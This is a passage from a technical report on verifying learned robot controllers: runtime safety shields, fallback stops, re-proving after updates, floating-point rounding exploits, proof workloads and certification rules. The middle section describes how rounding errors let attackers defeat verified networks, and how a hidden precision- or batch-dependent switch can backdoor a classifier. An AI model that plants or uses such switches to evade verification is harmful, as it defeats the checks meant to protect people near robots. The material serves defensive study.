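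2. The shield takes one time step of that motion and appends a complete stopping manoeuvre.
3. It computes all the space the robot could occupy during this pair, and all the space people could reach in the same time.
4. If the two never overlap, the robot carries out the step, and the shield stores the attached stop.
5. Otherwise, the robot carries out the last stop that the shield proved safe.

Suppose the corridor robot drives at 1 metre a second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and repeats the check every tenth of a second. A visitor may approach at up to 1.6 metres a second. If the robot holds its speed for one more step and then brakes to a stop, it travels 0.6 metres in 1.1 seconds, and the visitor could cover 1.76 metres in that time. To keep half a metre between them, the robot needs a gap of at least 2.86 metres, which is the protective distance recalculated for each action.

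The scanner measures a gap of 3 metres, so the robot drives on for a tenth of a second. If the visitor stood still, the gap is now 2.9 metres and the next check passes as well. If she walked towards the robot at the maximum speed assumed in the proof, the gap is 2.74 metres and the check fails. The robot then begins its reserve stop. It travels another half metre in one second while the visitor covers at most 1.6 metres, leaving a gap of at least 0.64 metres.

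The shield assumes worst-case behavior from the visitor only for the next 1.1 seconds. Each new measurement then replaces that assumption with her actual behavior.

### Why a proved stop always exists

The guarantee has no time limit, even though each check covers only about the next second. The proof uses induction to establish that at the start of every time step, the shield has a stop that it has proved safe from the robot's current state.

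- At the first step the robot is standing still, and staying put is the stop.
- Suppose the claim holds at some later step. If the new pair passes the check, the robot carries out the motion, and the attached stop begins exactly where the motion ends. If the pair fails, the robot carries out the first part of the stored stop, and the proof still covers the rest of it. Either way, the shield has a proved stop at the next step.

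Checking takes time, so the shield works one step ahead. The designer can have it treat a late answer as a failed check, which makes the robot brake. A slow computer then makes the robot brake more often without making it dangerous.

The barrier certificate h for the braking robot uses the same idea. An offline verifier has to show that the network keeps h ≥ 0 from every certified state, while a shield only has to check one proposed action from the current state.

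The shield examines only the proposed motion, so the check is the same whether a network with 32 neurons or one with billions of parameters produced it. The exponential growth with the number of state variables also largely disappears, because the analysis starts from one measured state plus a small error rather than a large starting set that must be cut into boxes. The shield still has to compare every moving part of the robot with every part of a person's body in every time slice. An arm with six moving parts, a person modelled as ten body parts and a stop lasting 57 time slices would need 3,420 comparisons. A second person would add another 3,420.

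### A robot arm beside a worker

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) tested this method on a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person is working. The network outputs new joint positions five times a second, and the shield checks the motion 250 times a second, which would amount to 7.2 million small proofs in an eight-hour shift. Each check takes half a millisecond on average on a laptop, an eighth of the time available.

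The shield encloses each segment of the robot's arm and each part of a person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap. It assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres a second. The arm normally moves gently, but in an emergency stop it uses the full braking power that the manufacturer allows. A joint at top speed then stops in about 0.23 seconds, during which a person's hand could travel 45 centimetres. If the joint braked within the limits used for normal movement, it would need 1.1 seconds, and the hand could travel 2.3 metres.

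The simulated person repeats a recorded movement, walking up to the table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and timing. The researchers trained one network with the shield and one without. An episode is one attempt to reach a target.

| Task | Dangerous collisions without the shield | With the shield | Reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random target | About 20% of episodes | None | About 65% for both networks |
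| Person blocks the shortest path | About 25% of episodes, late in training | None | Only the shielded network learned it |

The shield therefore didn't reduce success in either task, although training was slightly slower in the first. In about 10% of the episodes with a random target, the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

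The arm had no dangerous collisions, as expected from the proof, so the more informative result is that it remained useful. But the test was a simulation with a single recorded movement, and the analysis assumed that the arm follows its planned path exactly.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

Other shields take far more computing time. The one in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* checks every action against a set of a thousand logical formulas. In Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, it multiplied the running time by 31 to 40 but changed only 5 to 11% of the actions. The shield was still needed because a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five of the best controllers, even though they had no collisions in 100 test runs.

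The researchers saved time by doing part of the work offline:

1. A sampling program divides the input space into regions and estimates which ones are safe.
2. The network verifier Marabou tries to prove each of these regions safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. This may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
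4. While the robot runs, it calls the shield only when the current input lies in one of the merged regions.

The table gives the range over five controllers for each task. Running times are multiples of the time without a shield.

| Task | Running time, shield always on | Share of steps that need the shield | Running time, shield on only where needed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 | 29–45% | 13–22 | 41–65% |
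| Robot navigation without a map | 4.4–4.8 | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 | 21–71% |

The offline proofs for Particle World took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per controller on a cluster with 160 processors. The researchers skipped these proofs for the robot task, so the savings in the second row come with only a probabilistic guarantee. One robot controller needed the shield in 1.3% of steps but took 1.6 times as long as without it, probably because looking up the region takes time too.

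With this combination, the size of the network matters again because Marabou has to analyse it, and every new version needs a new partition. The combination makes sense for a small network with a slow shield. The robot arm would gain little, because its shield already finishes in an eighth of the available time.

### Interfering less

A shield that stops a robot too often makes the robot useless. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023), a follow-up to the arm experiment, describes an attempt to avoid emergency stops by looking further ahead. Before the arm begins an action, a program checks the whole action followed by a stop, not just the first time step. If the check fails, one version tries random alternatives until one passes, and the other moves the target to a nearby point that looks free. The original shield still checks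 every time step, so neither version can make the arm less safe.

In a simulated reaching task beside a person, the shield alone intervened in 2.5% of the network's steps, or about ten times per 400-step episode. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that both versions cut this to about once per episode. Random alternatives did not reduce performance, and nearby targets reduced it slightly. A real arm running the networks also moved more smoothly with either change.

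A simpler approach is to penalise the network during training whenever the shield intervenes. The same study found this hard to tune. A weak penalty changed nothing, and a slightly excessive one taught the network to avoid interventions however badly it then did the task. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) uses a more informative penalty, based on an estimate of how much of the surrounding state space would lead to a violation. This penalty can apply before a violation occurs. The estimate comes from sampling, with a probabilistic guarantee, because full verification would take too long during training. Networks trained this way entered fewer unsafe states, including in real navigation tasks, but they would still need a shield if no violation is acceptable.

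Much of the remaining loss in performance comes from requiring the arm to stop before anyone can touch it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) replaces this rule with a limit on the arm's kinetic energy at contact. The limit depends on which part of the body the arm could hit and whether the arm could trap it. Earlier experiments had found that an impact must be 5 to 20 times faster to cause serious skin injuries when the person is free to move away than when they are trapped. The shield therefore applies the stricter limit only when the arm could clamp someone against the table or between two of its own segments.

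This makes the arm faster near people, but it also assumes that someone has described the furniture and that the person won't push into the arm hard enough to get hurt. The method limits only the initial impact, so a separate mechanism has to relieve lasting pressure. *ContactRL* (2025) uses a simpler energy limit that doesn't account for clamping. Its shield reduces the speed v of an arm with mass m whenever ½mv² would exceed a fixed value.

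When a policy imitates human demonstrations, a shield that makes the robot swerve may put it in positions that no demonstration covered, where the network behaves unpredictably. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a shield for diffusion policies that only slows or stops the robot along its intended path. They also left speed out of the network's inputs, so that slowing the robot doesn't give the network unfamiliar inputs. The shield runs a thousand checks a second, although verifying a diffusion policy itself is far beyond current tools.

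They simulated three manipulation tasks while a ball moved around the table, with 100 runs for each. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, no safety guarantee | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Filter that changes the robot's path | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Slowing along the path, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
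| Slowing along the path, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Staying on the path clearly works better than swerving, but the average success rate is still about 20 percentage points below the standard controller's. Römer and colleagues also list a second unsafe configuration, apparently their own system with the shield switched off, which averages 70%. If so, the interventions barely lower the success rate, and most of the loss comes from how the system turns the network's actions into a smooth path. The user faces the same loss either way, and on the hardest task success fell by about half.

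*X-Safe* (2026) reports a much smaller loss of performance than earlier safeguards for robot arms. Its method removes unsafe actions from the network's options, but the guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to surroundings that hardly change. No shield can let a robot pass when a person is blocking its way, so the freezing robot problem remains.

### What the shield takes on trust

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a shield's guarantees are relative to its model of the world. A shield won't prevent a danger that the model leaves out. It can keep a robot out of every state that the model labels "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

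The 2024 arm shield handles known errors by enlarging the space a person could reach to allow for the largest measurement error and delay. For example, an error of 5 centimetres and a delay of 50 milliseconds add 13 centimetres at walking speed. The shield can also use different sensors from the network. The corridor robot's network could steer by camera while its shield measures distances with a laser scanner. The safety argument then doesn't depend on the vision network, which avoids the hardest problem described in the section on cameras. Thumm and Althoff note that their method also works with light curtains, although the robot would have to move more cautiously.

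However, separate sensors don't help with a person whom none of them detects. Researchers often give the shield better information than a hospital could. The arm experiments assume or use motion tracking to locate the person. In one simulated benchmark, Thumm and colleagues gave the 2023 shield the exact position of every obstacle. They did this because obstacles can hide one another from a laser scanner, and allowing for everything hidden would have made the shield more restrictive.

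When assuming the worst case is too pessimistic, a shield can work with probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues describe a rule that permits an action if the chance of an accident within a set number of steps is no higher than a limit, assuming the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The robot's actual accident rate can exceed this limit. In one of their examples, a risky action has a 10% chance of an accident, a safe action has none, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the robot could take only safe actions afterwards. A robot that takes the risk all four times has a 34% chance of an accident. Shields that keep track of risks already taken avoid this, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

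Many of the shields in their article also depend on a finite model of the world, which a program analyses before the robot starts. The best methods handle billions of states, enough for only about nine variables with ten levels each.

### When stopping isn't safe

The induction requires a state in which the robot can safely remain for as long as necessary. For an arm on a table, standing still is such a state. But standing still isn't always safe, even in a simple game. In one benchmark from the 2023 study, a robot must press the right button, and a button can become forbidden the moment the robot touches it. A robot that stopped there would be breaking the rules, so the researchers left the button rule out of the shield.

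Road vehicles are the most important case. In *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) check a car's intended path together with a fallback manoeuvre. They account for every behaviour that traffic rules permit other road users, and call the resulting guarantee legal safety. Like RSS, this guarantee covers only accidents that the car would cause. In tests on recorded city traffic, the car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored all other road users.

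A car needs those traffic rules because its fallback takes long to complete. At 30 metres a second, braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 7.5 seconds to stop, about 33 times as long as the arm takes. Another car at the same speed covers 225 metres in that time. If the shield had to assume that the other car could go anywhere, it would rarely find a safe path.

Even a successful stop may leave the car in a motorway lane with traffic approaching from behind. The guarantee of legal safety may still hold, because other drivers have a duty to avoid the car, but the passengers could be hurt if a driver fails to do so. A better fallback would end on the hard shoulder, provided the shield can prove that the shoulder is free. For a pavement robot crossing a road, the fallback should end on one of the two pavements, and the shield has to prove before the robot leaves the kerb that it can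 get there. This makes the robot wait longer, and on a busy road it may never cross.

Other machines need different safe states. Könighofer and colleagues mention landing as a fallback for a drone. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes model predictive shielding, in which the shield replaces an unsafe action with a recovery that still leads towards the goal. Close contact makes safety harder to define. Römer and colleagues tried several tasks on a real arm, including feeding a person with a fork. If the fork stops in the person's mouth, it is safe only while the person keeps still.

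A walking robot can't stop safely mid-stride. Its safe state is standing in balance or sitting down, and it may need several steps to get there. *Shield-Loco* (2026) applies predictive safety filtering, a form of shielding, to walking policies. But if only a learned policy can keep the robot balanced, the fallback is also a neural network, and the safety argument again depends on that network's behavior. A developer could train a small network just to bring the robot to a standstill and try to prove that it works, but a humanoid has far more state variables than closed-loop verifiers can currently handle.

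## Keeping a proof valid through updates and new sites

Suppose a developer proved that a humanoid's fallback network always stops it safely. The proof would cover one set of weights in one body, on the floors and among the people that W allows. Companies now change all of these while their robots are in service, so the developer would soon need another proof.

### How fast the fleets are changing

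Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on a single day in September 2026, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. It had about 3,000 cars in December 2025, according to filings with the US road-safety regulator cited in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By October 2026 it had about 4,000, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The 20,000-car plan comes from unnamed sources of the news site Semafor. In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

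Pavement robots are spreading too, though many stand idle. Serve Robotics has 2,000, but it used only 792 on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Serve Robotics expands DoorDash deal, adds Grubhub post-Uber Split*. The company served two Los Angeles neighbourhoods in 2023 and 40 by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). The same article reports that some cities have resisted. Glendale imposed a moratorium on delivery robots, and Chicago banned their expansion.

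The exact number of humanoid robots is unknown. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese manufacturers alone. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, counts wheeled robots as humanoids, and its rival Unitree objects to that. The middle count comes from Counterpoint Research, which found about 16,000 installations in all of 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026.

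El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% of these humanoids are used for entertainment, 27% for research and data collection, 19% for guiding people in public places, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. Most don't do household or factory work, but performers and guides work near the public, which makes them harder to verify than a machine behind a fence.

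It is harder to find out how often the software changes. Serve Robotics' *Serve Launches Robot Delivery with Wonder* (2026) announces Moxi 2.0, a new version of the hospital robot from the first section, for hospitals across the United States. It has a new model and 15 times faster processing, so the weights, hardware and sites therefore change together. Coco Robotics (2026) launched a new pavement robot that may also use bike lanes and roads, and says that data from the fleet continuously improves its AI. It doesn't say how often it releases updates, so the monthly releases in the calculation below are an assumption.

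### What voids a proof

An update voids only the parts of a safety claim that depend on what changed. The table uses the symbols from the first section.

| Change | What it alters | What the developer has to prove again | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | π | The network check and the closed-loop analysis | Braking rules, control envelopes and shields, which don't depend on the weights |
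| Compression to fewer bits | π | The same | The same, and often the old case splits |
| New processor or software library | The arithmetic that computes π, and perhaps the reaction time | That the robot still computes the verified function, to within a stated error | The rest, if the reaction time stays within its limit |
| New body, brakes or load | f | The plant's motion and any certificate that depends on it | Facts about the network alone |
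| New site | X₀, W and sometimes P | The closed-loop analysis, if the new conditions go beyond the old ones | Everything, if they don't |

Suppose the corridor robot carries enough infusion bags to make it a quarter heavier. If its brakes still exert the same force, they slow it at 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1, the same reduction as on the wet floor in the section on certificates. The old certificate therefore fails, even though the software has not changed.

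Compression replaces each number in the network with a nearby one that takes less memory. If the robot stores a laser distance of up to 10 metres in 8 bits, the 256 possible values are about 4 centimetres apart, so rounding shifts the distance by up to 2 centimetres. With 4 bits and 16 values, the shift can reach 33 centimetres, two thirds of the half metre that the property requires. The weights are rounded too, and their errors combine from layer to layer.

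A proof remains valid after any change that stays within its assumptions, so a developer can plan for changes by proving more than the first site needs. For example, one proof could cover every load from an empty drawer to a full one. The load then becomes another variable, and cutting its range into ten slices makes ten times as many boxes to check. That is less work than proving twenty loads separately, but more than proving five. The robot also performs worse if it can't measure its load, because it has to brake as early with an empty drawer as with a full one.

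### When the computer rounds differently

A new processor can change the controller even if every weight stays the same, because it may add numbers in a different order. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit such differences in networks that nobody had tampered with. They used image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to be complete, and searched in three steps:

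1. Darken an image until the verifier only just confirms that no small change can alter its classification. If the image were darker by another ten-millionth, the verifier would no longer confirm it.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that comes closest to altering the classification.
3. Add random changes of about two ten-millionths to the resulting image until rounding in the real program pushes it into the wrong class.

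The researchers had to repeat the search for each of five ways of computing the same network, because each made different rounding errors. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports attacks that succeed with unaltered test images, without needing a specially darkened one.

Deliberate sabotage is much more dangerous. Szász and colleagues built a hidden switch from the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A classifier of handwritten digits with this switch was right 98.11% of the time at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another of their switches depends on the order in which numbers are added. On one graphics processor, a network with that switch classified 98.11% of the images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. Engineers often test in large batches to save time, but a robot's controller normally handles one measurement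 at a time, so their tests could miss such a switch.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how much rounding matters when nobody is trying to cheat, using a certifier that does its own calculations exactly. The certifier calculates an upper bound, L, on how much a one-unit change in the input can reduce the winning class's lead. If that lead is m, no change of size ε can alter the classification as long as m > L·ε.

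For three ordinary image classifiers, rounding produced false guarantees, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the sizes people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search of the test images found no false guarantees.

Murray then added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But a 32-bit number near one million has to be a multiple of 1/16, so the additions lose much of the small signal that decides the class. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier guaranteed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those guarantees were false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 guarantees (7.9%) were false.

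To fix this, Murray calculates a bound D on the rounding error for all inputs within ε and requires a lead of more than L·ε + D. The check takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It loses few valid guarantees except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of them. For a robot, a closed-loop proof could include this bound as one more disturbance in W. The parked-bed robot's proof allowed pushes of up to 15 centimetres per step, far more than rounding would normally cause. However, Murray's method doesn't cover networks built from smooth functions, such as the quadrotor and docking controllers.

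Developers could also fix the order of addition. Szász and colleagues explain that simple interval bounds then cover the network as it actually runs, provided the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. But *TAO* (2025) points out that making computations repeatable in this way slows them down and takes engineering effort. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is itself an NP-hard problem.

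Jia and Rinard suggest arithmetic with a fixed number of digits as an alternative, as do Szász and colleagues. Sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order, provided they don't grow too large for the computer. The developer then has to verify the rounded network, since a verifier designed for ordinary floating-point numbers may not work for it.

Current tools aren't ready to verify the program itself, including its rounding, although that would be the simplest approach. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, a tool answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. One difficulty is that rounding can break even obvious properties. The function x/(|x| + 1) should always rise with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic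 it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

The most practical policy for a robot developer is probably to keep the weights, processor, software library and batch size fixed, and to treat a change to any of them as a new release.

### Reusing the previous proof

Verifying a new release can sometimes reuse work from the previous one. Branch and bound produces a record of the splits it made and which of the resulting cases it could settle. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that stores this record as a tree and uses it to verify the next version of the network.

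In the two-neuron example from the section on single networks, the verifier first tried the whole range of x and failed, then cut the range at x = 0 and proved both halves. If the weights change slightly, the same cut will probably still work. A verifier that starts with the two halves computes two bounds instead of three. More generally, a record that ends in n cases contains n − 1 failed attempts, so skipping them can save nearly half the work, but no more.

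IVAN saves more work by improving the record of the old proof. It removes splits that hardly tightened the bound, and when it needs new splits, it favours the neurons that helped most last time. In a small example from the paper, a proof from scratch takes nine bound calculations, simple reuse takes five, and the full method takes three.

The researchers also work out how large a change in the last layer's weights the old splits can tolerate. For a property about a single output, the largest allowed change is the old proof's margin divided by the largest possible size of the signals entering that layer. In the two-neuron example, the bound was 0.5 and the limit 0.6, so the margin is 0.1. The signals are at most 1 and 0.5, with a combined length of about 1.12, so the old split still proves the claim if the output weights, 1 and −2, move by a combined length of no more than about 0.09. Changing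 −2 to −1.95 is within this range, but changing it to −1.8 is not, and the verifier would have to recompute the bounds to see whether the proof still works.

The table below shows how much faster IVAN was than verification from scratch. A number below 1 means IVAN was slower. The first two columns are for compressed networks, and the other three are for networks in which the researchers changed every weight at random by up to the stated percentage.

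| Network | 16 bits | 8 bits | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider network | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper network | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

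IVAN verified compressed image classifiers 2.4 times faster on average than starting from scratch. It did better on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where it was 9.5 times faster for networks compressed to 16 bits and 3.1 times faster for those compressed to 8. The largest speed-up was 43 times, on a verification problem that had taken 75.5 seconds from scratch. Speed-ups on slow problems like this one matter most, because easy problems take little time anyway.

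At a 10% change, four of the five networks took longer with the old record than without it, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change alters a network more than compression or light retraining usually does, so IVAN should suit small updates. It also needs both versions to have the same arrangement of neurons, so it can't help when a company switches to a model with a different design.

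These results are for single networks. In a closed loop, a developer could similarly reuse the cuts in the starting set, or test whether the old certificate still works with the new controller. If it does, the developer doesn't need to train another. But the closed-loop tools lose most of their precision on the plant, so the speed-ups in the table may not carry over.

### A year of proofs

The yearly workload for a fleet is roughly

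releases × configurations × boxes × time per box

Each combination of hardware and site, called a configuration here, needs its own proof. For example, if 20 configurations each receive 12 releases a year, and each proof covers a million boxes at 33 seconds per box, as in the enlarged quadrotor problem, verification takes 7.9 billion seconds, or about 251 machine-years. Running all year, 251 servers could keep up.

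| Change to the illustration | Servers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 251 |
| Two releases a month instead of one | 502 |
| 40 configurations instead of 20 | 502 |
| One more state variable, cut into ten slices | 2,510 |
| Two more state variables | 25,100 |
| Four more, enough for one person walking nearby | 2.5 million |

The number of robots doesn't appear in the formula, so Waymo could grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 without another proof, provided the new cars have the same software and hardware and drive in the same places. But new cities and vehicle models add work. Waymo is preparing its latest driving system for two models, and if each model needed its own proof in each of the 13 metropolitan areas, there would be 26 configurations to verify.

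With 251 servers, the company also has to wait a month for each release's proofs, which finish just as the next release is due. That is too long if the release fixes a dangerous fault. Finishing within a day would take about 7,600 servers, but the company would need them only twelve days a year and could rent them.

The total is 2.2 million server-hours a year, which would cost $6.6 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Two more state variables would raise the annual cost to $660 million. The Los Angeles Times reports that Serve's projected revenue for 2026 is $26 million.

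A growing company can therefore handle more releases and configurations by adding machines in proportion, but it can't keep up for long this way if it also adds state variables. Faster methods don't help much with added variables either. If IVAN's average speed-up of 2.4 applied here, the company would need 105 servers instead of 251, but that reduction would offset less than half of one additional variable.

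These figures are only illustrative. The caveats about the quadrotor estimate also apply here, and a certificate could replace many of the boxes. The formula leaves out the people who write the models and requirements for each new site.

### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems can already take over some of that human work. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Murray reviewed the work throughout and checked that the definitions, axioms and main theorems expressed the intended mathematics. Rocq then checked that the theorems follow from the definitions and axioms, so their validity doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the steps in between.

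For a robot, the definitions are the plant model f, the starting states X₀, the disturbances W and the property P. An AI system could draft them from data sheets and floor plans, translate a safety engineer's requirement into logic, or try settings for a verification tool. This could avoid much of the repeated translation between specialists that the review from CERN describes.

But a proof checker can't detect a wrong assumption about the world. If the AI system assumes that nobody on a children's ward moves faster than 1.6 metres a second, Rocq will accept a correct proof based on that number. Somebody who knows the ward has to notice the mistake. Reading a draft is usually quicker than writing one, but with 20 configurations that change several times a year, people may stop reading carefully.

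A proof also doesn't always cover the program that people use. Murray's proofs cover the mathematical method, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program with no formal proof.

AI systems don't remove the worst-case difficulty of checking a network either, because the NP-completeness result applies to the problem, whoever solves it. A single bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a network is safe. If every safe network had one, every NP-complete problem would have short proofs for its "no" answers as well as its "yes" answers, which most computer scientists doubt. So for some safe networks, even a perfect mathematician would probably need a proof too long to write out.

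Robot controllers may rarely be that difficult, and AI systems could help by finding structure that ordinary verifiers miss, such as the independent copies in the section on single networks. They might also find certificates for machines that now need millions of boxes, or prove control envelopes for tasks that don't have them yet.

Even with a proved envelope, a verifier has to check after each release that the new weights obey it. This check took about 20 minutes for each of the two aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues proved safe.

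## What certification rules ask for

Teuber and colleagues' check of an aircraft network takes about 20 minutes per release, but no aviation authority requires it. None of the aircraft, road vehicle or robot rules below requires a formal proof about a learned controller. Most require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe in its operating domain (the places, speeds and weather it may work in, and the people it may work among). A manufacturer can include a proof in that evidence, along with tests, simulations and service records.

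### Aircraft

Aviation standards grade each component by the harm its failure could do. At level A a failure could bring down the aircraft, and at level D its effects would be minor. For conventional software at the upper levels, engineers must also show that their tests exercise the whole program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a neural network passes this check trivially. Every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test case can give 100% coverage.

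European regulators therefore also want evidence about the learning process. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests questions to ask an applicant. They include how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the tests cover edge cases, and how anyone would notice if the network got worse after deployment.

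According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first reject any learned component at level A or B and accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are among the best candidates for exhaustive verification, and they meet the training condition because their designers trained them to copy a table. But a component that can steer one aircraft into another probably belongs at level A or B, so EASA would reject it no matter how strong the proof. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with a less critical component, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. It is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data, and test results.

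Most robot controllers would fail EASA's second condition, since developers usually train them by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Draft guidance from EASA (2026), open for comment until August, addresses such training for the first time, along with operations in which no person is present. The formal rules are also at an early stage. EASA describes its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, as detailed specifications that apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add this general framework to the rules for each field of aviation.

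The industry standard meant to show manufacturers how to comply, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. The committee's August 2025 slides (SAE International, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page for the European half of the committee, still lists a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, and a study of reinforcement learning expected in June 2027. The first edition covers only levels C and D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA dislikes the draft's emphasis on how developers work and would rather evaluate the finished network, which is what an exhaustive proof does.

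Formal methods are so far an option for certification, but there is no agreed procedure for using them. A 2023 project by EASA and Collins found that they can help meet several certification objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. The project also tried them on a network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods a developer should use to meet EASA's objectives. A company that spends months on a proof therefore can't be sure how much it will count toward certification.

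EASA's conference paper suggests that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This is encouraging for AI systems that write proofs, because a proof that Rocq has checked would seem to meet that condition.

### Road vehicles

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two because countries certify cars differently. The global technical regulation suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The draft isn't in force. Under the United Nations depositary notice (2026), countries have six months to object, and since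 the draft arrived on 28 July 2026, that period can't end before late January 2027.

Both texts require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer supports this claim with a safety case and an audited safety management system, its procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Under the global regulation, validation must combine simulation, a test track and real roads (UNECE's summary, *ADS*, 2026). After launch, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

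The drafters of the new UN rules deliberately avoided fixed tests. The drafting group's co-chair explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session record in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that they also set no single numerical threshold. The rules therefore leave room for a proof, but they don't define "competent and careful" driving precisely enough for a verifier to prove that a controller achieves it. An older UN regulation on lane-keeping systems, No. 157, models such a driver as one who needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a danger and then brakes at up to about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity. A verifier could compare a controller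 with that model.

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The Commission's 2026 amendment prepares the way for approving unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, with extra requirements on performance and validation. Parking at very low speed is a good place to start because the car needs little room to brake and can usually stay where it stops. In the United States, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has proposed a programme in which participants would submit independent assessments of their safety cases and report periodically and after particular events.

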